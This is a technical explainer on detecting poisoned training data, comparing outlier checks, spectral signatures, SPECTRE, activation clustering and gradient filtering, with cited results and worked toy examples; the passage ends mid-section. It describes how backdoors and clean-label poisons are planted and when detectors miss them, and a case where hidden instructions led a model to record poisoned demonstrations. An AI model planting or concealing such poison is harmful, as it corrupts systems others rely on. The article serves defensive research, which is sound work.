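# Detecting Poisoned Training Data: Outlier Checks, Gradient Clustering and the Limits of Dataset Hashing

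## What is training-data poisoning, and what would it mean to detect it?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, such as a photograph labelled "frog" or a sentence paired with the word that follows it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its outputs fit the examples. In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of these examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. Each example added or altered in this way is called a poison.

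Data poisoning is older than today's large neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first known case to 2006, against a program that generates signatures for computer worms. It also lists incidents outside the laboratory. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and spammers sent millions of emails in the hope of retraining Gmail's filter. Both systems were learning continuously from what the public sent them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) knew of no real attack on the huge datasets that developers scrape from the web, but they showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that one would have been cheap.

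Data poisoning differs from two related kinds of attack that leave the training data unchanged. An attacker can tamper with a finished model by editing its parameters or adding malicious code to the file that a supplier distributes. An attacker can also manipulate the model's inputs at run time, which the literature calls evasion. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) shows why the difference between evasion and poisoning matters, using the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't use evasion because it can't change the competitor's messages, but it can poison the filter by sending its own email to people whose inboxes supply the training data. Of these three attacks, a scan of training data can detect only poisoning, so a model trained on clean data may still have had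 its parameters edited.

### What attackers want

Early poisoners mostly wanted to make the whole model worse. In one spam-filter attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the spam contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter retrained on it began to block legitimate mail too. This kind of damage shows up in any routine accuracy test.

Poisoning can make a model misclassify one chosen input without a noticeable drop in its overall accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image network 1,099 times to tell dogs from fish. Each run used a different test image as the target and included one poisoned image among about 1,800 training images. The network misclassified the target every time, while its overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%.

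A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used a picture of a plane with one altered pixel and the label "bird". With as few as 250 poisoned images, 5% of the images under one label, their models scored 92–93% on ordinary test images, the same as cleanly trained models. They also gave the attacker's label to close to 90% of the test images that contained the trigger.

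The plane labelled "bird" is a mislabelled poison, and a person who compares the picture with the label will see the error. A clean-label poison has the right label. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a film review, labelled "positive", that finds the characters a little bland but credits James Bond with saving the film. The label is fair, but after enough such reviews a model may come to treat the name as praise and rate hostile sentences as positive whenever he appears in them. Searching the data for the name would not reliably find the poisons, because *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) got a similar effect from 50 poisons that never mentioned Bond. Human readers also miss many clean-label poisons. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which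 48 professional annotators inspected the products of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons with altered content and intact labels, which is close to guessing.

### Where poison can get in

Collections of captioned photographs are often too large, or too restricted by copyright and privacy law, to distribute whole. Carlini and colleagues explain that the maintainer instead publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries. An outsider who buys a lapsed domain on the list can choose the picture users get, but not its caption. Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and found that in 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in each, and 0.79% in the most exposed. Wikipedia's text is distributed as periodic snapshots, and if a snapshot catches a bad edit, the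 edit stays in it even if moderators undo it on the site minutes later. Wan and colleagues point out that when developers invite the public to submit examples for tuning chatbots, an outsider need only submit a poisoned one.

The next step is cleaning, which means discarding duplicates and broken files, filtering out junk, and correcting or adding labels. Developers often pay others to do this or start from a set that a third party has already curated, so this is the stage where a supplier has the most freedom to alter the data. A supplier may also pass on poisoned data without knowing it. In one experiment in *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a powerful model collected demonstrations for training a smaller one, and instructions hidden in its environment led it to record poisoned demonstrations. The smaller model trained on the poisoned set succeeded at ordinary tasks more often than the clean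 baseline, so a buyer who judged the set by its results would have preferred it.

Engineers then split the dataset into shards, which are separate files or portions that many machines can store and read at once. A contributor may also supply a whole shard. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) uses "shard" for the part of a collection hosted on one server or domain, so an outsider who takes over the domain also controls the shard.

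Insiders have the greatest reach once the data is in storage, where outsiders mostly can't touch it without breaking in. An employee with write access can alter a file, replace a shard or point the training run at another copy. The same employee could also have changed a label or a filtering rule earlier, during cleaning. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, tells developers to guard the data against insiders and malicious network activity from the moment they take it in.

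### Representations and gradients in a two-parameter model

Many statistical checks examine what a network does with an example and pay little attention to the raw example. A model with two parameters is enough to show how. It rates film reviews. For each review it takes x₁, the number of praising words minus the number of hostile ones, and x₂, the number of times the name James Bond occurs, and it computes the probability that the review is positive:

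p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

Suppose that training has so far reached w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The model goes by tone and ignores the name.

The per-example gradient is the change in the parameters that one training example, taken alone, would call for. In this model, with the usual measure of error, it comes to (y − p) × (x₁, x₂), where y is 1 for the label "positive" and 0 for "negative". (Textbooks give the gradient the opposite sign, as the direction in which the error grows. Comparisons between examples come out the same either way.)

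| Review | (x₁, x₂) | Label | p | Change in (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, no mention of Bond | (2, 0) | positive | 0.88 | (0.24, 0) |
| Hostile, no mention of Bond | (−2, 0) | negative | 0.12 | (0.24, 0) |
| Hostile, names Bond, mislabelled | (−2, 1) | positive | 0.12 | (−1.76, 0.88) |
| Lukewarm, names Bond, clean label | (0, 1) | positive | 0.50 | (0, 0.50) |

The two honest reviews both move the model towards slightly more weight on tone. The mislabelled poison has a gradient about eight times as large, which moves the model towards less weight on tone and more on the name. A check that compares gradients would detect it immediately. The clean-label poison also differs from the honest reviews in the table, since it moves only the weight on the name. But the same lukewarm review from a sincere viewer would produce exactly the same gradient, so no calculation on that example alone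 could show whether it was poison. In a real network, the gradient has one entry for every parameter, and there can be billions of parameters.

A representation is the vector of internal activations that a trained network computes for an input. In the toy model, the activations are the two products w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which the model adds together. At weights (1, 0), the hostile Bond review has the representation (−2, 0), the same as a hostile review that does not mention Bond. If training on many poisons changes the weights to (1, 4), the hostile Bond review's representation becomes (−2, 4). The sum is then 2, and the model gives the review a 0.88 probability of being positive. The larger second weight makes the backdoor work, but it also moves the poison's representation far from those of reviews that do not mention Bond. Tran and colleagues saw something similar with photographs. Their method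 could not separate the poisons using raw pixels, but it could using the representations of a network whose training data included the poisons.

Whether a poisoned example stands out depends on which model computes its representation, and when. Researchers usually read this representation from one of the network's last layers. Shafahi and colleagues made a correctly labelled frog picture whose representation, in a clean network, overlapped with that of an airplane. When they retrained all the layers with the poisoned picture included, its representation moved back among those of the other frogs.

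### How to score a detector

A check for poisoned data flags training examples for removal. Its recall is the share of all poisoned examples that it flags, its precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Two more measures describe the model the defender then trains on the remaining examples. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The attempts are repeated trials for a targeted attack and test inputs containing the trigger for a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right.

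Any one of these can mislead. Han and colleagues tested several defences against a targeted clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attack poisoned 500 of these images. Their own method, SAGE, compares each image with a few that an expert has already verified as clean or poisoned. EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest, and Deep k-NN drops images whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. The rates below are calculated from average counts over 20 trials at one attack strength.

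| Defence | Images removed | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 96% | 54% | 0.8% | 5% | 89.9% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 12% | 0.3% | 41% | 5% | 87.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 8% | 17% | 0.4% | 10% | 90.1% |

SAGE and EPIC had the same attack success rate, one in twenty, but EPIC discarded two-fifths of the data and still left about 440 poisons in. Deep k-NN left even more, and the attack still mostly failed, so an attack can fail even when a defense has low recall. However, Deep k-NN removed only 225 of 50,000 images, which should hardly lower accuracy by five points. Some other difference between the defended and undefended runs probably accounts for part of the drop, and perhaps for part of the protection too. Clean accuracy can also show when a defense does too much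 damage to the model. In the backdoor tests, a method called FLARE held attack success to about 10% or less, but the resulting models classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary images correctly.

Similar names can also refer to different measures. Han and colleagues report a "false-positive rate among removed examples", which is one minus precision. For SAGE in the table, that figure is 46%, while the false-positive rate as defined here is 0.8%.

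Precision depends heavily on how rare the poison is. Suppose a check has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If 500 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, about half of the examples it flags are poisons. If 100 in a million are poisoned, it flags 95 poisons and some 10,000 clean examples, so its precision is below 1%. In practice, a defender can't calculate these figures directly, because measuring recall requires a list of the poisons, which exists only where researchers planted them. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, a short guide, adds that it is hard even to distinguish a poison from a legitimate but unusual example.

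### Two separate questions

So far this section has discussed whether data looks wrong. A defender can also check whether the data has changed since an earlier point, usually with a dataset hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact bytes. NSA and its partners recommend using anomaly detection to remove suspicious examples before training and hashes to reveal changes in storage or transit. Vassilev and colleagues suggest cleaning the data first and then protecting the cleaned set.

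Comparing a dataset with its fingerprint shows whether it has changed, not whether it is poisoned. A dataset that was already poisoned when its owner first took the fingerprint will still match it. Carlini and colleagues warn that a photograph will fail the comparison if someone has merely resized it, even though the change is harmless. An outlier check, in turn, may miss changes that the fingerprint would reveal. If an insider swaps one ordinary-looking shard for another, the check may find nothing wrong with the replacement. An attacker may also delete examples, which *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) counts as a form of poisoning, and then there is no suspicious example left to flag.

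## How do statistical outlier checks find poisoned examples?

A statistical outlier check gives each training example an outlier score, which measures how far the example lies from the bulk of the data. The defender then removes the examples with the highest scores before training the final model. The checks differ in how they measure distance. Most handle one label at a time, because a picture labelled "bird" is best compared with other pictures labelled "bird".

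### Distance from the class centre

The simplest score is an example's distance from its class centre, the average of all examples with the same label. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two such filters for tasks with two classes. The sphere filter removes any example more than a set radius from its class centre. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres, so it ignores differences that don't help to tell the classes apart.

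They also worked out a certificate for such filters, which is an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Damage here means the model's average loss on test data, where loss is the measure of error that training minimises. Suppose an attacker adds poisons equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean examples. Poisons that the filter removes do no harm, so only those that pass it count. For any setting θ of the model's parameters, let

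U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε × largest loss on any example that could pass the filter

The combined loss at θ on clean and poisoned data can't exceed U(θ), whatever poisons the attacker chooses. Training picks the parameters with the lowest combined loss, so the trained model's combined loss can't exceed U(θ) for any θ. The defender therefore searches for the θ that minimizes U, and the minimum is the certificate.

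The limit holds only if performance on training data carries over to test data and the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. It also requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training could get stuck. This excludes neural networks trained as a whole. The calculation needs a clean copy of the data, so Steinhardt and colleagues propose using it to assess defences at the design stage. The limit covers only the average loss, which a backdoor barely changes, so a low limit is not evidence that there is no backdoor.

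The results varied widely between datasets. On two image tasks, telling a handwritten 1 from a 7 and a dog from a fish, none of the attacks tested pushed the error above 4%, even with poisons equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified worst-case errors were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, poisons equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gave the attack many ways to place poisons within the permitted radius.

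Those filters measured distance from the true class centres, which a real defender doesn't know. When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the centres from the poisoned data instead, 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. The poisoned examples had pulled a centre towards themselves and tilted the line between the two centres, so the filter let them through. With 5% poison or less, the certificate still showed that the digits were safe. A follow-up, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), describes attacks that get past a range of such filters with at most 3% poison.

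### Disagreement with the nearest neighbours

A poisoned example can be a typical distance from its class centre but still lie closest to examples of another class. The clean-label frog picture described earlier had a representation that overlapped with an airplane's, so its closest neighbours were airplanes. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch to detect poisons. For each training example, the check finds the k examples with the closest representations and counts their labels. If the example's own label isn't the most common one, the check removes the example.

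The choice of k matters because poisons can be one another's neighbours. If five poisoned frogs sit close together among the airplanes, then with k = 3 each one's nearest neighbours could all be other poisoned frogs with the same label, and the check would keep all five. With k above 10, most of the neighbours are airplanes, so the check removes the frogs. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but a large k is fairly safe. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to one to two times the number of examples in the largest class. Beyond that, the neighbourhood includes too many examples from other classes and the check begins to discard clean data.

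They tested the check on CIFAR-10 against two clean-label attacks. In the feature-collision attack, 50 poisons have representations close to that of one target image. In the convex-polytope attack, five poisons surround the target.

| Attack | Check | Poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
| Feature collision | Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
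| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from class centre | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

The check had nearly perfect recall but lower precision. In the convex-polytope test, each training set had about 500 images, so a 4.3% false-positive rate means the check removed about 21 clean images along with the five poisons.

In both tests, the network had also learned its representations from clean data, and the defender was filtering only the images for a final round of tuning, which helps the check a great deal. That advantage can disappear when the whole network retrains, as it did for the frog picture, because the poison's neighbours then share its label. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the check may work less well against attacks without this clustering, and Han and colleagues' test supports this, since the check found 8% of the poisons. *Bullseye Polytope*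 (2020) presents a newer attack that withstood both the neighbour check and the distance filter better than the convex polytope attack did.

The check can also fail when class sizes are unequal. If the target's class had less than about 70% as many examples as the others, there were sometimes too few clean neighbours to outvote the poisons. Duplicating the smaller class's examples before running the check fixed this.

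### Spectral signatures

Backdoor poisons share a trigger, which the checks above make little use of. A network that has learned the trigger responds to it in every poisoned example, so the poisons' representations all shift in roughly the same direction. Tran and colleagues call the resulting trace a spectral signature, and their algorithm looks for it.

1. Choose ε, an upper limit on the share of poisons under any label, and train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
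2. Run every training example through the trained network and collect the representations, label by label.
3. Average the representations under each label and subtract that average from each of them.
4. Put the centred representations into a matrix, one per row, and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the representations vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection on v: τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², where R(x) is the example's representation and R̄ the average for its label.
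6. Under each label, remove the highest-scoring examples, up to 1.5ε of the class.
7. Train a new network from scratch on what remains.

In the two-parameter film-review model, suppose that 95 warm reviews have the representation (2, 0) and that five hostile Bond reviews, falsely labelled "positive", have the representation (−2, 4). The average is (1.8, 0.2). After centring, the warm reviews are at (0.2, −0.2) and the poisoned reviews are at (−3.8, 3.8). The direction of greatest variation is (−1, 1)/√2, which gives each warm review a score of 0.08 and each poisoned review a score of about 29. Real reviews would also vary among themselves, and whether the method works depends on how much.

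Tran and colleagues reported 16 main runs on CIFAR-10, testing eight backdoors at both 5% and 10% poison (250 or 500 images added to a class of 5,000). The check removed every poisoned image in nine of the runs. In the worst run, it left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. In all 16 runs, retraining brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the rate at which a cleanly trained network makes the same mistake. When they merged cats and dogs into a more varied "pets" class, the check removed every poisoned image in all eight runs where that class was poisoned.

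The algorithm removes many clean images along with the poisons. At ε = 5%, it removes 375 images under each of the ten labels, 3,750 in all, and at most 250 of these are poisons, so its precision can't exceed 7%. The retrained networks still scored 92–93% on ordinary images, so losing the clean images did little harm on this dataset.

The singular values, which measure the variation in each direction, show why the method works. For clean birds, the largest was 1,194. Adding planes labelled "bird" raised it to 1,613. For cats, adding poisoned cars raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. In both cases the new second-largest value was close to the old largest one (1,207 for the birds and 1,031 for the cats), as expected if the poisons had added a new dominant direction and left the natural variation mostly unchanged.

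### How far apart must the groups be?

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method is sure to work. Let ε now be the exact share of poisons in a class, let Δ be the difference between the mean representation of the poisons and that of the clean examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If this condition holds, there is a cut-off such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples score above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisons score below it. This gives a stronger guarantee on recall than on precision. At ε = 5%, the cut-off catches at least 95% of the poisons, but nearly as many clean examples could also score above it.

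The condition depends on the share ε because the gap between the two means adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the groups' own variance along the line between them. When this added variance is large enough, the direction of greatest variation must point largely along that line. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie many standard deviations from its mean, then implies that the two sets of scores are largely separate. Rare poisons add little variance, so their mean has to lie much farther from the clean mean to have the same effect.

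| Poisons' share of the class | Distance that guarantees separation | Variance added by poisons 11σ away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 10.9σ² |
| 5% | 11σ | 5.7σ² |
| 1% | 24σ | 1.2σ² |
| 0.1% | 77σ | 0.12σ² |

These distances assume an infinitely large population. For a finite sample, the proof replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the distances to 14σ at 5% and 100σ at 0.1%. The proof also requires more examples as ε shrinks.

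The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection can still work when poisons are closer than 77σ. Even poisons at 5σ may be easy to find, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for worst-case distributions and real representations are usually better behaved. Tran and colleagues call the constants somewhat arbitrary, and the scaling is more informative. If poisons become 50 times rarer, the distance needed for the guarantee grows about sevenfold, but a network won't necessarily place rare poisons farther out than common ones. An attack that needs only a handful of poisons is therefore much harder for this method to catch than one that needs hundreds. Stealthier attacks also deliberately keep the poisoned and clean groups close together.

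In experiments, the difficulty appears well before the poisoned share falls to 0.1%. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) varied the number of poisons in a one-pixel backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. With 512 or more, the spectral check found them and removed the backdoor completely. With about 64 to 256, the attack worked to some degree (125 poisons gave it a 63% success rate) and the check failed. It removed clean images and kept the poisons, so the retrained model was more susceptible to the trigger than one with no defence.

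### Whitening and several directions at once

Hayase and colleagues attributed the failure to natural variation in the clean data. Photographs of deer differ from one another in many ways, and in some directions this variation is far larger than any that a few poisoned examples can add. The direction of greatest variation is then unrelated to the poison.

Suppose the clean representations in a class have a variance of 100 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and 5% of the class are poisoned examples displaced by 8 units in direction B. The poisons raise the variance in B to only about 4, so the spectral check, which uses the direction of greatest variance, picks A, where the poisons look ordinary. Whitening corrects this by dividing each coordinate by the standard deviation of the clean data in that direction. The variance in A becomes 1 while the variance in B stays at about 4, so the check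 now picks B, where the poisons are displaced by 8 standard deviations.

But the defender has only the mixed data. Whitening with the mixture's ordinary covariance (the table of variances and correlations) would divide B by its inflated standard deviation too, so both directions would have a variance of 1 and the signal would be lost. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves more generally that after ordinary whitening all directions have the same variance, so the direction of greatest variation is effectively random.

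SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the mean and covariance, which a small fraction of corrupted examples can't shift by much. The known guarantee for the estimator assumes that the clean data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and requires a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The networks in the CIFAR-10 tests gave 4,096-dimensional representations and there were only 5,000 images per class, so SPECTRE first projects the representations onto a smaller number of leading directions. Using too few directions may lose the poison's signal, while using too many makes the robust estimate fail. Hayase and colleagues found that the method could fail completely even with a moderate 60 directions, so they added a procedure for choosing the number automatically.

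The last step is the score. Some backdoor attacks use two or three triggers in the training data, which spreads the signature over several directions, so a score based on one direction misses many poisons. Using an example's total distance from the centre avoids this but lets in noise from all the irrelevant directions. SPECTRE takes a middle course with the quantum entropy (QUE) score, from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). If h is a whitened representation and Σ the covariance of all the whitened data, then

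τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here I is the covariance that perfectly whitened clean data would have, ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of the weights. In effect, Q weights each direction by how far its variance exceeds 1. At the setting α = 4, the direction with the greatest excess has a weight of e⁴, about 55, a direction with half that excess has about 7, and a direction with none has 1. Setting α to zero gives the total squared distance, and letting it grow without limit gives the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues counted the poisons that each version left behind:

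| Attack | Total distance (α = 0) | QUE (α = 4) | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, 500 poisons | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two triggers, 250 poisons | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three triggers, 62 poisons | 22 | 5 | 5 |

In the one-pixel attack, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned examples tested, including the range where the plain spectral check did harm. It still needs an estimate of the number of poisoned examples, because it removes 1.5 times that many examples, and a separate step to work out which label is under attack.

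### Tuning the check for code models

The number of directions also matters outside image recognition. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) re-examined the spectral check on models that write short summaries of Python functions. Each poisoned example contained a function with a trigger that didn't affect what the function did, and a fixed summary claiming that the function loads safely from disk. They tested three kinds of trigger, each with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and all nine attacks succeeded every time when there was no defence.

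Earlier work on code used ten singular vectors by default and removed a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues tried 28 settings against each attack, varying the number of vectors from 1 to 50, the share of data removed, and the network that supplied the representations. In five of the nine cases, the best setting left a lower attack success rate than the default. The rate fell most, from 100% to 4%, for a trigger with randomly varied code at 5% poison. With the same trigger at 10% poison, even the best setting left the rate at 99%.

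When 1% of the data was poisoned, using ten or more vectors cut the attack success rate to 11% on average, while using three or fewer left it at 98%. This fits the earlier explanation that rare poisons add too little variance to show up in the top few directions. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error. In a smaller test at 1% on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, raising the number of vectors from 10 to 50 halved the success rate of two attacks but had no effect on the third.

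These best settings give better results than a defender should expect, because Le and colleagues chose them by measuring how often the attack still worked, which requires knowing the trigger. A defender who knew only the poisoning rate could still choose a sensible number of vectors, and Le and colleagues suggest a rough way to estimate that rate. If the held-out test data come from the same poisoned source, a heavily poisoned model will score suspiciously well on them. At 10% poisoning, their models' scores for matching the reference summaries rose from about 18 to 26.

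They also found that recall was a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived. Across all their settings, its rank correlation with the success of the defence was only 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean correlated more strongly, at 0.76, partly because it also reflects how much poison there was to begin with. A real defender can't calculate either figure.

### Clustering the activations

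The spectral check and SPECTRE remove a fixed quota of examples even from a clean class, whereas activation clustering can mark a class as clean. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, observe that a poisoned network can give the same answer for different reasons. It classifies an ordinary speed-limit sign as a speed limit because of the sign's own features, but it gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of the stop sign's features plus the sticker. The activations in the last hidden layer should reflect this difference.

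The method trains a network on the suspect data, collects those activations for each label, and compresses them to ten dimensions. It then divides each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. But k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide whether either cluster is suspicious.

The quickest way to tell whether a class is poisoned is to compare the sizes of its two clusters. Classes with 15% poison usually split 15 to 85, with the poisoned examples in the smaller cluster. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70. A defender who assumes that an attacker can't poison more than a certain share of a class can treat any cluster below that share as poison. Another option is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes,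 but one poisoned class scored 0.09, while some clean ones scored 0.11.

In the most reliable but slowest option, the defender removes a cluster, trains a new network without it, and uses that network to classify the removed examples. Clean examples mostly keep their labels, while poisoned ones are mostly assigned to the class they came from because the new network has never learned the trigger. This test gave the correct result for every class tested.

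In the tests, clustering identified poisons with 99.97% accuracy on handwritten digits and made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. The same procedure on the digits' raw pixels was only 59% accurate. A human reviewer can also inspect the clusters. Among film reviews labelled negative, the most prominent words in the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the trigger itself, a made-up signature.

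However, all of these tests had at least 10% poison, and clustering, like the spectral check, has trouble with rare poisons. k-means picks the split that most reduces the spread within clusters. Separating the poisons from the rest reduces it by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², the same quantity as in the separation condition. Splitting a bell-shaped clean class through the middle reduces it by about 0.64 times the variance in its widest direction. If the poisons are too few or too close to the clean examples, splitting through the middle reduces the spread more, and the poisons end up inside an ordinary-looking cluster. Subtle triggers also cause problems. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where the representations of poisoned and clean images don't separate well.

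### When the poisoned group is no longer small

Too much poison can defeat these checks too. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) combined the two methods and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on small chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". The spectral part ranks each image's score within its class. The clustering part flags the smaller cluster only if it makes up at most 35% of the class, to avoid flagging clean classes that split roughly in half. The fused score is the average of the rank and the flag.

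The poisoning rates in this study are shares of the whole dataset, and the share within the target class is much higher. If the target class originally makes up a fraction q of the dataset, and the attacker takes a fraction p of the dataset from other classes, adds the trigger and changes the labels, the target class grows to q + p and its poisoned share is p/(q + p). On CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the dataset doubles the target class from 5,000 images to 10,000, so half of the class is poison. The X-ray target class was originally larger, at 25.8% of the data, so after the same 10% poisoning only 28% of the class was poison.

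The table gives averages over five runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

| Dataset | Poison in dataset | Poison in target class | Clustering recall | Spectral AUROC | Fused AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
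| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

In the last row both checks failed, and the backdoor worked 97% of the time. Clustering probably failed because of the 35% guard. If k-means divided the class into its clean and poisoned halves, neither half was small enough to flag. Tamang confirmed that the check flagged no images in these runs but did not examine the clusters. Raising the guard to 50% would not help much, because many clean classes also split about evenly, and size can't show which of two equal halves is poisoned. Retraining without one of the clusters might still work, since that test doesn't depend on size.

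Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral check fails, but its geometry may be the reason. The check measures distance from the average of the whole class. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, that average lies ε‖Δ‖ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned mean, where Δ is the difference between the two means. At 5% poison, the poisoned mean is 19 times as far from the class average as the clean mean is. At 50%, the two means are equally far from it on opposite sides, so they differ only in the sign of their projections, which the check removes by squaring.

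The gentler decline in the spectral figures comes mostly from the scoring. The study ranks images within each class and then pools the ranks, so every clean class also has top-ranked images. If 28% of the target class is poison, even a perfect ranking puts some poisons at the 72nd percentile, below many clean images from the other class. I calculate that a perfect ranking within the target class would give AUROCs of 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 on the X-rays, almost exactly what Tamang measured. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives 0.959, 0.851 and 0.778, and only the last measured figure is far lower.

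A stricter rule, which flags an image only if both checks agree, had a similar limit. The spectral check counts only the top tenth of each class as suspicious, so in one X-ray run with 235 poisons in a class of 1,449 images, the rule could flag at most 145. It flagged 145 poisons, 62% of the total, while clustering alone found all 235 with no false alarms.

Clustering also raised false alarms on unpoisoned data. It flagged nothing in clean X-rays, but two of the five runs on clean CIFAR-10 flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. The other three flagged nothing, although the five runs differed only in their random starting point. Tamang suspects that some of the trained networks had learned natural subgroups within a class, which k-means then split off as if they were poison.

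## How does clustering gradients reveal poison?

Checks that compare representations struggle when a network places poisons among clean examples, but a defender can compare per-example gradients instead. An attacker can make a poison look ordinary, but it only works if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that helps the attack, and the gradient describes that movement. In the two-parameter model, the clean-label Bond review had a fair label and unremarkable text, but its gradient moved only the weight on the name.

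Earlier work found that fine-tuning a language model (training a ready-made model further on a smaller dataset) on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) took 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and scored each by how well its gradient aligned with the gradients of the harmful answers. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% in a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. The insecure code was not planted as poison, and the scoring needed samples of the bad behaviour, which a defender looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. The methods below mostly look for structure in the training gradients themselves.

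### Outlier scores from gradients

Harmful poisons should stand out because of how gradients balance at the end of training. The gradients of all the examples then add up to roughly zero, because otherwise the algorithm would keep adjusting the parameters. If the poisons have moved the model away from the settings that suit the clean data, the clean gradients on average point back towards those settings, and the poisons' gradients must balance them. For a poisoned share ε, the poisons' average gradient points the opposite way from the clean average and is (1 − ε)/ε times as long, which is 99 times at 1% poison. Individual clean examples can also have large gradients, but these point in many directions and mostly cancel out.

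*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) filters out examples whose gradients are both large and aligned. The defender trains a model, computes each example's gradient at the final parameters, and scores the gradients along the direction in which they vary most, as the spectral check does with representations. The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples, retrains, and repeats this a few times. If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, a version of the algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, the average gradient of the clean data at the final parameters is at most of the order of σ√ε, however many parameters the model has. For many older filters, the error grows with the number of parameters.

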